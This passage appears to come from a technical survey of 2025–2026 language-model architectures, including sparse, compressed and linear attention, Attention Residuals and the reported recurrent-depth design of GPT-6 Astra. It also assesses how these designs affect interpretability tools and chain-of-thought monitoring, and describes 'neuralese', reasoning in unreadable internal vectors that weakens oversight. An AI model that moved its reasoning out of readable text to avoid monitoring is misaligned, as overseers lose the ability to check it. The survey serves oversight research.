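The M2 team also tried sliding windows. It took a model with full attention, converted part of the attention to sliding windows, and kept training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the proportion of full attention, the position encoding, and whether to mix the two kinds within a layer or between layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares one such hybrid with full attention. The last three rows below are scores after fine-tuning:

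| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Common words in a 32,000-token text (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Common words in a 128,000-token text (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (MTOB, into English) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecom (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
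| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A laboratory that ran only the first three tests would have missed the damage from sliding windows, which appeared on long texts, as Raschka also emphasises in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. The results on agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, were more mixed than MiniMax's early account suggested. That account, presented in LMSYS's *No Free Lunch*, describes every variant as extremely poor on such tasks, but the sliding-window model won two of the seven in the published comparison.

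Sun blamed the failure on attention heads that form early in training, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the text. Further training could hardly change these heads. The team tried to identify them and keep full attention in them, but found it nearly impossible to find them all.

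This explanation leaves open whether sliding windows would have worked in a model that had used them from the start. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later reported an experiment suggesting that the windows themselves have a weakness. It compared two versions of a 10-billion-parameter model that read the same number of tokens per step. One version read the first block of the text and a window of recent text, while the other selected what to read by content. Throughout training, the window version was worse at predicting text from agent tasks.

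### A verdict on one design

Scholak (2025) argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that many readers had misread M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. MiniMax had concluded only that its alternatives were not ready for a product of M2's size. Scholak's team builds hybrid models and so had a stake in the argument, but MiniMax, in its account with LMSYS, also calls the return to full attention a pragmatic choice and "not a rejection" of the general direction.

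Scholak's main technical point was that MiniMax had chosen by hand which parts of the model should keep full attention. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron project had automated that choice by training a network whose layers could each switch between several kinds of attention, then searching for the best arrangement. Three full-attention layers, seven sliding-window layers and 26 linear layers can be arranged in about 30.5 billion ways. The Jet-Nemotron models were fast and did well on standard benchmarks, but had only 2 to 4 billion parameters. Scholak conceded that nobody had shown the method working at close to M2's size.

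Scholak also pointed out that M2 keeps its reasoning from every earlier turn of a conversation. Its context therefore grows quickly, and the computation required for full attention increases fastest in the work M2 was designed for. A day after Scholak's post, Kimi's developers reported that a different linear attention design matched or beat full attention.

Scholak's reading has held up well. MiniMax moved away from full attention within a year, but it chose sparse attention for M3, so the model isn't evidence that the company was wrong to doubt linear attention.

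### How M3 chooses what to read

M3 has about 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active per token, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), 57 of its 60 layers use MiniMax Sparse Attention. Each of these is an ordinary grouped-attention layer with a small extra component, the index, that decides which parts of the text the layer will read. For each token, the layer works as follows:

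1. It computes a short index query for each group of heads. Every earlier token already has a short index key, which all the groups share.
2. It takes the dot product of the index query with every earlier index key.
3. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the highest score of any token in it.
4. It keeps the 16 highest-scoring blocks for each group. The block containing the current token always gets one of the 16 places.
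5. It runs normal softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks and ignores the rest.

In symbols, with q′ and k′ for the index queries and keys, the score of block b for token i is

score(i, b) = max over tokens j in b of (q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ) / √d′

where d′ is the length of an index key. A text of a million tokens has about 7,800 blocks, so each group reads 0.2% of them, or at most 2,048 tokens.

Choosing whole blocks is coarser than choosing single tokens, but it suits GPUs, which read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), which describes an earlier design of this kind, adds that high attention scores tend to cluster, so useful tokens often have useful neighbours. Lai and colleagues varied the block size between 32 and 128 tokens and found little effect on quality.

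The index needs its own training method because selecting the top 16 is all-or-nothing and so provides no gradient. Lai and colleagues train the index to imitate the attention weights of the main heads, averaged over each group. They had to stop this training signal from reaching the rest of the model. When it did reach the rest, they believe, training simplified the model's attention patterns to make them easier for the index to predict, and the model's general abilities declined.

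#### Speed and quality

VentureBeat reports that in MiniMax's early measurements, M3 processed a million-token input 9.7 times as fast as M2 and generated output 15.6 times as fast. MiniMax also says M3 uses a twentieth of M2's computation per token at that length. But M2 accepts only about 192,000 tokens, so nobody could use it at that length, and the two models also differ in size.

Lai and colleagues compared two versions of a 109-billion-parameter test model that differed only in their attention. At a million tokens, the version with sparse attention read input 14.2 times as fast as the other and wrote output 7.6 times as fast. It also needed 28.4 times less arithmetic for attention.

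The design's total computation still grows with the square of the length, though with a much smaller multiplier, because the index compares each token with every earlier one. VentureBeat's description of it as "sub-quadratic" therefore isn't quite right. If index keys have 128 entries, a length that reproduces the 28.4-fold saving, the index does almost 90% of the remaining attention arithmetic at a million tokens, about eight times as much as attending to the tokens it selects.

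The sparse model performed about as well as the full-attention model in tests. After three trillion training tokens, the sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU and the full-attention model scored 67.0. On BBH, a harder set of reasoning tasks, they scored 66.6 and 67.7. The team also converted a trained full-attention model to sparse attention, a kind of change that had failed with sliding windows. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. This fits Sun's explanation of the earlier failure, since a retrieval head can still reach any part of the text if the index selects the right block.

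Sun's warning about benchmarks applies here too. Most of these are standard tests on a model a quarter of M3's size, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval. M3's performance is somewhat reassuring. MiniMax reported that M3 beat GPT-5.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, so sparse attention did not keep it far behind the leading commercial models of the time.

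#### What became of the engineering obstacles

Sparse attention avoided most of the obstacles from 2025 because it keeps the ordinary KV cache. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, supported M3 from the day of its release, including prefix caching and speculative decoding, though its developers had to rewrite some of the code for generating text so that it could check several drafted tokens at once. However, M3 still has to store every key and value. Selecting blocks only reduces how much of the cache the chip reads for each token, so M3 doesn't save memory the way state-space models do.

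### DeepSeek V4 compresses before it selects

DeepSeek's V4 models also reduce the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through the network. In Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges the cache entries of each short run of tokens into one, and an index picks which merged entries the layer reads. In Heavily Compressed Attention, the model merges much longer runs and reads all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer also read uncompressed entries for a window of recent tokens.

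*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 layers of the smaller V4-Flash each select 512 merged entries, while another 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek reports that, at a million tokens, the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of one that uses a common form of grouped attention.

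DeepSeek has continued in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses a revised form of compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers. Qwen, another Chinese model family, has its own version of sparse attention with an index. Several developers therefore have designs that fail the narrow test, although DeepSeek still describes V4 as a transformer.

### Which tools need adapting

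M3 keeps the residual stream, the feed-forward layers and the attention weights. Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and transcoders should therefore only need retraining, and the logit lens should work as before. These judgments, and those below, are based on the published designs, not on interpretability experiments on the models.

Sixteen blocks of 128 tokens cover any text of up to 2,048 tokens, so M3 attends to all of a short text such as "The capital of France is" in every layer, as with full attention. The differences matter in long agent transcripts, where an auditor would also most want to know what a model attended to.

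Researchers would first have to change their attention tables to show which blocks the index selected next to the attention weights. In a full-attention model, a weight near zero means that the head compared two tokens and they matched poorly. In M3, a zero can also mean that the index left out the token's block, so the head never made the comparison. The selections are also informative in themselves. When Lai and colleagues plotted them, every group selected recent text and the first block, but the groups differed in which distant parts they selected.

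Studying a head from its learned weights becomes harder, because what it attends to now also depends on the index's matrices and on neighbouring heads. In the test model, 16 heads shared each selection and the index learned from their average, so it might not select a block that mattered to only one head.

Activation patching could mislead in a new way. Suppose an agent's transcript contains an email about a planned shutdown, and a researcher overwrites the activation at the word "shutdown" to see whether the email affected a later decision. The change might lower the block's index score enough for M3 to drop the whole block. The later token could then no longer attend to the block's other 127 tokens, and the researcher could attribute their effect to the one word. Repeating the test with the original block selection held fixed would separate the two effects. Fast gradient-based approximations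 of patching would miss the change in selection, for the same reason that gradient descent can't train the selection directly.

An attribution graph can hold the block selection fixed along with the attention weights, but then it can explain neither the weights nor why the model read those blocks.

DeepSeek V4 requires more work because each compressed entry blends several tokens, so an attention weight no longer points to a single token. The blend is a weighted sum, so researchers can still calculate each token's share of an entry, but they would have to derive and test that version of the table. Patching one token's cache entry is harder for the same reason. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that V4's attention memory is not a set of independent entries for each token, so a researcher who changes one token must recompute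 every entry that includes it.

V4 also widens the residual stream into several parallel vectors, a change that has nothing to do with sparse attention. If X is the set of vectors before a layer F, the set after it is

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

where A mixes the vectors into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the old vectors with each other. The model computes all three partly from the current token's own vectors. A probe can read the layer's input AX, which has the usual width. But the stream is no longer a plain running sum, so researchers would have to re-derive the logit lens and attribution graphs with A, B and C held fixed for each prompt.

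| Tool | MiniMax M3 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, steering vector, sparse autoencoder | retraining | retraining, after choosing which vector to use |
| Transcoder | retraining | retraining |
| Logit lens | none | re-derived for the wider stream |
| Activation patching | re-derived to control for block selection | re-derived for selection and compressed entries |
| Attribution graph | re-derived, by also fixing the selection | re-derived for compression and the wider stream |
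| Attention-head analysis | re-derived to include the index | re-derived, with several tokens per entry |

Neither design should much weaken the case for monitoring the chain of thought, because a result from a late layer can still get back to an early one only through written text.

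## Kimi K3: a very large model in which most attention layers are linear

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, committed to linear attention just as MiniMax gave it up. It published a small hybrid model in October 2025, and in July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a descendant about 58 times as large. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion of them for each token, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. It has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough from the developers of a program for running language models.

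*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models of the time, and ahead of every other model the company tested. Outside rankings were roughly similar. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark of professional work and second only to Fable 5 on another.

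Its successor, K3.1 Pro, did slightly better against its rivals. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 in October on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models, and the best open-weight models were some months behind again. Still, a model with linear attention in three-quarters of its layers had come close enough to the best to count as a frontier model.

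### How Kimi Delta Attention updates its memory

Each linear layer in K3 has 96 heads, and each head keeps a table S of 128 by 128 numbers. Plain linear attention adds every new key and value to its table and never removes anything, so if a text gives two values for the same key, the layer later reads back their sum. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) corrects the table as it goes. For each token it does the following:

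1. It decays the memory, multiplying each row of the table by its own number between 0 and 1: S̃ = Diag(α)S.
2. It looks up what the table now holds for the current key, r = S̃ᵀk, and erases a fraction β of it.
3. It writes the same fraction of the new value v in its place.

The last two steps fit in one formula:

S_new = S̃ + βk(v − r)ᵀ

The model computes α, β, k and v for each token. Keys have length 1, so reading the same key immediately afterwards gives (1 − β)r + βv. With β = 1 the new value completely replaces the old one, and with β = 0 the only change is the decay.

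Suppose a text states that Anna works on floor 2 and Ben on floor 5, and later that Anna has moved to floor 4. To keep the arithmetic short, let each key have two entries and each value one, with (1, 0) as Anna's key and (0, 1) as Ben's. After the first two statements the table is (2, 5). If the third arrives with α = (1, 0.9) and β = 1, the layer computes

decay: (2, 5) → (2, 4.5)

erase Anna's old value: (2, 4.5) → (0, 4.5)

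write her new one: (0, 4.5) → (4, 4.5)

Anna's key now returns 4. Plain linear attention would have ended with (6, 5) and put her on floor 6. Ben's value has faded a little, which the model could have avoided by keeping the second entry of α at 1.

Real keys overlap, so changing one fact disturbs others. If Ben's key were (0.6, 0.8), a table of (2, 4.75) would return the right floor for both people. Moving Anna to floor 4 would change the table to (4, 4.75), and Ben's key would then return 6.2 instead of 5. As SGLang points out, a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 keys that don't overlap, so a head that stores more facts than that can reduce the interference but not eliminate it.

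Gated DeltaNet, KDA's closest relative, has a single decay number for the whole head. The developers of AliceAI, a model with 80 billion parameters, tried both designs in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. The developers therefore adopted KDA, also with three linear attention layers for every full attention layer.

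The decay also gives the model information about order and distance, because older tokens have passed through more of it than recent ones. K3 therefore has no separate position encoding in any layer. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that he knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omitted it entirely.

### Why a quarter of the layers keep full attention

A fixed-size memory loses details from long texts, as the Mamba experiments showed, but full-attention layers can retrieve them. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proved that extra linear layers cannot always make up for missing full-attention layers.

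Their proof concerns a chain of lookups that the model must complete in a single run, without writing out intermediate steps. Each answer determines which entry to look up in the next table. The text lists the tables in reverse order, so a recurrent layer reads the tables for later lookups before it can know which entries will matter. For a chain of L lookups, L + 1 layers of full attention are enough. A hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers fails, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each of them. For three lookups, four full-attention layers are enough, but a hybrid with two fails even with 134 million linear layers after each.

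This sounds devastating for hybrids, but it holds only under the condition

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2))

where H is the number of heads, d their width, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the text. With K3's 96 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is about 197,000. For three lookups the exponent on the right is 1/16,384, so the text would need a length that takes more than 86,000 digits to write down. The theorem places no limit on what a hybrid can do with a million tokens. Ye and colleagues themselves describe the task as theoretical and say that its practical implications need checking. It helps to explain why full and linear layers are not interchangeable, but developers have to find the right proportion by experiment.

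*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes such an experiment, with ratios from 24 linear layers per full-attention layer down to three. Short standard tests were of little use for choosing a ratio. Among the Gated DeltaNet models with 340 million parameters, the one with no full attention had the highest average score, 44.2%. The reason to keep full attention is that it improves recall from long texts. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) cites the same study in support of about three linear layers per full-attention layer, the ratio K3 uses.

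K3.1 Pro replaced K3's 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. According to Raschka, each of these has an index that selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for the layer to attend to, while the 69 KDA layers are unchanged. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) had guessed less than three months earlier, in August, that Moonshot would replace its full-attention layers in some future model, because they take a lot of compute to process long prompts.

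### The Kimi Linear experiment

The main evidence that this design does not reduce quality comes from Moonshot's own test in October 2025. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, with a version that had full attention in every layer and a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot trained all three on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

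| Model | MMLU-Pro (4,000-token context) | RULER (128,000-token context) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Hybrid with KDA | 51.0 | 84.3 |

The KDA hybrid scored best on general knowledge and long-text retrieval. Only seven of its 27 layers need a growing cache, which makes the cache about 74% smaller than if all 27 did.

The MMLU-Pro result is odd because the questions are short enough for full attention to cover everything relevant, so a compressed memory should not help. Results from Liu and colleagues, who trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, suggest a possible explanation. Hybrids reached a lower loss than ordinary transformers, but so did models that used full attention throughout and left out position encoding in some layers. Part of the benefit may therefore come from mixing layers that are sensitive to position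 with layers that are not. If so, a conventional transformer could get that part of the benefit too.

MiniMax's hybrid also matched full attention on standard benchmarks but fell behind on multi-hop reasoning at larger scale, which is a reason for caution here. K3's results are the best evidence so far against that worry, because a serious weakness in combining information should have shown up in long coding and office tasks, and K3 did well on those. But there is no full-attention version of K3 trained on the same data, so nobody knows whether full attention would have made it even better.

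### What became of MiniMax's engineering objections

The memory savings are large. According to SGLang, K3's cache takes about 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU, or 27 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used full attention, the cache would take about 105 gigabytes for a million tokens. The KDA tables add 54 megabytes per GPU in a setup with eight GPUs, however long the text is.

Prefix caching, one of the obstacles MiniMax listed, now works. According to SemiAnalysis, the vLLM software stores a copy of the KDA tables every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually begins. These copies use some of the memory that linear attention saves. Moonshot AI reports that over 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. The low-level code was also less of an obstacle, partly because an early version of K3 did most of the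 optimisation late in the project.

According to SemiAnalysis' account of the code, KDA's tables also use 32-bit numbers. This should reduce the rounding problem that MiniMax found in linear attention, but it takes twice as much memory as the more usual 16-bit numbers.

### What the 2.5-fold gain includes

Moonshot says K3 turns training compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, the previous generation. This figure reflects the combined effect of KDA, Attention Residuals (a new way of connecting layers), a sparser mixture-of-experts design that picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and better training methods and data.

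SemiAnalysis gives a separate figure only for Attention Residuals, a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency. If the gains multiplied, the other changes would together account for a factor of two in the 2.5-fold figure, and linear attention for an unknown part of that. This division is rough, because the experiments on older transformer improvements showed that such gains overlap. A single ratio also doesn't show whether the advantage grows with scale, which mattered a lot in the switch from LSTMs. The 2.5-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that linear attention makes models learn better. The case for linear attention rests on the Kimi Linear comparison and on needing fewer resources to process long texts.

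### Attention Residuals change the residual stream

K3 also departs from the transformer in a place that matters more to interpretability researchers than its attention layers do. In a standard transformer, the input to layer l is the plain sum of the embedding e and the outputs δ of all earlier layers:

h_l = e + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_(l−1)

As a model gets deeper, each early contribution is buried under dozens of later ones, and later layers have to write larger outputs to have any effect. Attention Residuals give each contribution a weight instead. In the version K3 uses,

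h_l = Σᵢ α_(l,i) bᵢ,  α_(l,i) = softmax over i of (w_l · norm(bᵢ))

K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks of up to 12 layers, and bᵢ is the summed output of block i. The embedding counts as b₀, and a layer partway through a block also receives the summed output of the earlier layers in that block. The weights are positive and add up to one. Each layer learns one vector w_l and uses it for every token, but the weights also depend on the bᵢ, so they differ from token to token. *Depth Memory* (2026) contrasts this with the standard design, which gives every previous layer the same weight. Raschka reports that the change improves results slightly but consistently, and adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model.

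The logit lens reads a prediction off an intermediate vector by assuming that later layers only add to it, which is not true here. Suppose a model has three blocks, and ignore the embedding and the normalisation. Block 1 contributes +2 to the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", block 2 contributes −1, and block 3 contributes nothing. The first layer of block 3 weights blocks 1 and 2 by 0.7 and 0.3, and the output step weights blocks 1, 2 and 3 by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

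| | Standard sum | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the start of block 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.7·2 − 0.3·1 = 1.1 |
| Final answer | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.2·2 − 0.6·1 + 0.2·0 = −0.2 |

The lens favours "Paris" in both models, but the second model answers "Rome". Block 3 added nothing about either city, so the answer differs only because the weights changed. Researchers could repair the lens by applying the output step's weights to the blocks finished so far, but they would have to guess how much weight later blocks will receive.

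Attributing an answer to layers changes in a similar way. In the standard design, a layer's direct effect on the scores is W_U·δ, with normalisation held fixed. In K3 it is

α_(out,n) · W_U·δ

for a layer in block n, where α_(out,n) is the weight the output step gives to that block. In the example, block 1's +2 counts for only 0.4. The calculation is exact as long as the weights stay fixed, but many experiments would change them. If a researcher removes block 2 and rescales the other two weights to add up to one, the score rises from −0.2 to 1. That is a change of 1.2, twice the 0.6 that block 2 had directly subtracted.

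The weights might help with interpretability, since they show which earlier blocks each layer draws on. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines whether seeing them is enough, by masking groups of sources and rescaling the rest. It also describes how the released code can produce misleading weights. If the learned query is zero, the formula gives a fixed mixture of the current block and an even average of the earlier ones, regardless of the prompt. A plot of those weights would seem to show the model's reasoning but contain no information about it.

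Steering methods also need some changes. A vector added to the residual stream of a standard transformer stays there for all later layers. K3 recomputes each layer's input from the block sums, so a vector added to one layer's input directly affects only that layer. To carry the vector to all later layers, researchers would have to add it to a block's sum, and each later layer would then scale it up or down.

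DeepSeek V4 had already replaced the plain running sum with several parallel streams. Two of the leading open-weight model families have therefore changed the part of the transformer that white-box tools rely on most, and neither change has anything to do with making attention more efficient.

### Other large hybrids, and whether they are transformers

Hybrids are now common among large open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with up to 397 billion parameters, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron family combines Mamba-2 layers with fewer attention layers. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). Raschka's architecture notes also list KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer.

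Developers can also convert a finished transformer into a hybrid, so a company that wanted to try one would not have to train a new model from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less than four GPU hours to choose which layers should keep full attention in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Further training then repairs most of the damage caused by the conversion.

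It is harder to say how far the design has spread among the very largest models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes K3's layout from its published configuration, but Alibaba did not disclose the layout of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max when it previewed the model the same week.

| Model | Mixing layers | Narrow test | Broad test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 full, 69 linear | not | transformer | transformer |
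| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 sparse, 69 linear | not | transformer | transformer |
| Qwen3.5 | one full for every three linear | not | transformer | transformer |
| Nemotron-H | mostly Mamba-2, some full | not | not | probably transformer |

K3.1 Pro has no full-attention layers left, so it fails the narrow test completely. But few people would say Kimi stopped being a transformer between July and October.

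The broad test separates Qwen3.5 from Nemotron-H by distinguishing linear attention from state-space layers. That distinction looks even weaker for these models than it did in the abstract. KDA has decay, as Mamba-2 does, and it also erases old values, which takes it further from the original form of linear attention. A judge who classed KDA as recurrence could reasonably fail K3 as well.

### What researchers have found inside hybrids

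The broadest study so far concerns massive activations, a few entries in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, usually at one particular token such as the first. They tend to occur with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention weight regardless of their meaning. In an ordinary transformer, massive activations persist through most of the middle layers.

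Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that in hybrids the values instead spike just before each full-attention layer and fall off in between. In test models with eleven linear layers for every full one, the peak came immediately before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. When the team trained small models with a single full-attention layer at different depths, the spike moved with that layer. The values fall off less between spikes when a larger share of the layers use full attention. In a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, tested with three different shares of full attention, the layers between spikes kept 18% of the spike's height at the lowest share and 78% at the highest.

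The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, including Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H. It also affects how the models work, since deleting just the four largest entries at the input to each full-attention layer reduced average accuracy by between 22% and 64% relative to the intact model.

This should affect where labs attach their interpretability tools. A few very large activation spikes can dominate a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. In a hybrid, the size of this problem depends on whether the chosen layer is just before or just after a full-attention layer. The problem may be smaller in K3 than in most hybrids, because its full-attention layers have output gates, which Su and colleagues found shrink the spikes but don't remove them.

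Liu and colleagues studied what each kind of attention does in small hybrid models. Full-attention heads without position encoding were good at finding relevant tokens anywhere in the text, but spread their weight broadly. The linear heads concentrated their weight more and seemed to reduce noise. To test this explanation, the researchers limited the linear layers to recent text and made the full-attention heads concentrate their weight more, without retraining. On one test, a hybrid trained on 4,000-token texts went from never finding an item hidden in 64,000 tokens to finding it 90% of the time. This improvement is stronger evidence for the explanation than a fit to the observed attention patterns alone, though the model had just 776 million parameters.

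Researchers can derive an attention table for the KDA layers, as they did for Mamba. Writing out the update rule in full gives the weight of an earlier token j for token i as

βⱼ qᵢᵀ [Mᵢ Mᵢ₋₁ ··· Mⱼ₊₁] kⱼ,  with Mᵤ = (I − βᵤkᵤkᵤᵀ)Diag(αᵤ)

K3 has one table per head, or 6,624 in total, which is far more manageable than Mamba's one or more per channel. The tables also show when information has been erased. In the example with Anna and Ben, the statement that Anna works on floor 2 gets a weight of zero once the text says she has moved. But each weight depends on every token in between, so patching one token can change how much the model reads from many others. K3 also applies a short convolution before the KDA step, and in Mamba the same component made it hard to isolate the influence of a single token.

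The table below shows how badly each tool is expected to break on K3. These estimates are based on K3's published design because the experiments above used other models.

| Tool | Size of break | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, sparse autoencoder, natural language autoencoder | needs only retraining | choose between a layer's input and a block's sum |
| Transcoder | needs only retraining | nothing further |
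| Steering vector | re-derived | add the vector to a block's sum |
| Logit lens | re-derived | use the output step's weights |
| Activation patching | re-derived | swap terms in the KDA tables; hold the block weights fixed |
| Attribution graph | re-derived | also fix the decay, keys and block weights |
| Attention-head analysis | none for the 24 full layers; re-derived for the 69 linear ones | use the table above |

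Monitoring the chain of thought should be about as useful on K3 as on a 93-layer transformer. KDA computes its keys and decay from the layer below, as Mamba does with its gates, so its memory adds little to the model's opaque serial depth. Attention Residuals only create shortcuts from earlier layers to later ones.

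## GPT-6 Astra: recurrent depth in a leading commercial model

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a news report claimed that the model runs some of its layers several times for each token. This technique, called recurrent depth or looping, does not change the attention layers. It matters because it lets a model compute more between written tokens, where nobody can read what it is doing. OpenAI did not confirm the report when it released the model.

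### What OpenAI has disclosed

The claim came from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the publication relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in internal vectors that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

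OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered within hours that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023. His point was that a model this shallow still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the next day, notes that The Information had also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

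Pachocki did not say whether Astra loops. Raschka points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4, but thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. When Hashim asked for them, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's post. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but does not mention looping or depth. The cause of this difference is disputed. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the same design.

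### How a looped transformer works

The Information compared OpenAI's approach to a model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), had trained from scratch with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers, in three groups: a two-layer "prelude" P, a four-layer block R and a two-layer "coda" C. For a text x, the model works as follows:

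1. The prelude turns the tokens into vectors, e = P(x).
2. The software fills a starting state s₀ with random numbers.
3. The block combines the state with e and computes a new state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). It does this r times with the same weights.
4. The coda turns the final state into probabilities for the next token, p = C(sᵣ).

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block receives e again on every pass, so the original text stays available however many times the block loops. The random start makes the block more likely to reach the same final state wherever it begins.

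During training, the software draws a new loop count for each text, with a target average of about 32 and occasional much longer runs. It sends gradients back through only the last eight passes, which keeps the memory needed for training from growing with the number of loops. Afterwards, whoever runs the model can choose r. More loops gave better scores, up to a point:

| Loops | Science questions (ARC-Easy) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
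|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Random guessing scores 25 on each of these tests. Increasing the loops from 16 to 32 added less than a point on each of the three, although Raschka reports that scores in school mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops after HellaSwag had levelled off.

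Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the looped model solved 9%. But the looped model did far more arithmetic for each token, about as much in training as an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. The comparison therefore shows that looping improves performance for a given number of parameters, but not whether it does so for a given amount of compute.

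SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, tested that separately. It ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the model narrower to offset the extra compute, and added experts to bring the parameter count back up. It estimated that this design needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. That saving is useful but far below the 50% to 90% that Kahn's article attributes to looped models.

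Looping saves memory for weights but usually not for the KV cache. A layer receives different inputs on its second pass and so produces different keys and values, which the software has to store separately.

### From the Universal Transformer to Loopie

The idea is almost as old as the transformer. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied a single block repeatedly and could let each token stop after a different number of passes. After each pass, the model added a learned "halting probability" to a total for each token, and stopped updating that token when its total crossed a threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, used a small router to decide how many passes each token got.

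Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. It has a learned exit gate, but Raschka found that the released code computes all four passes before choosing an output. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

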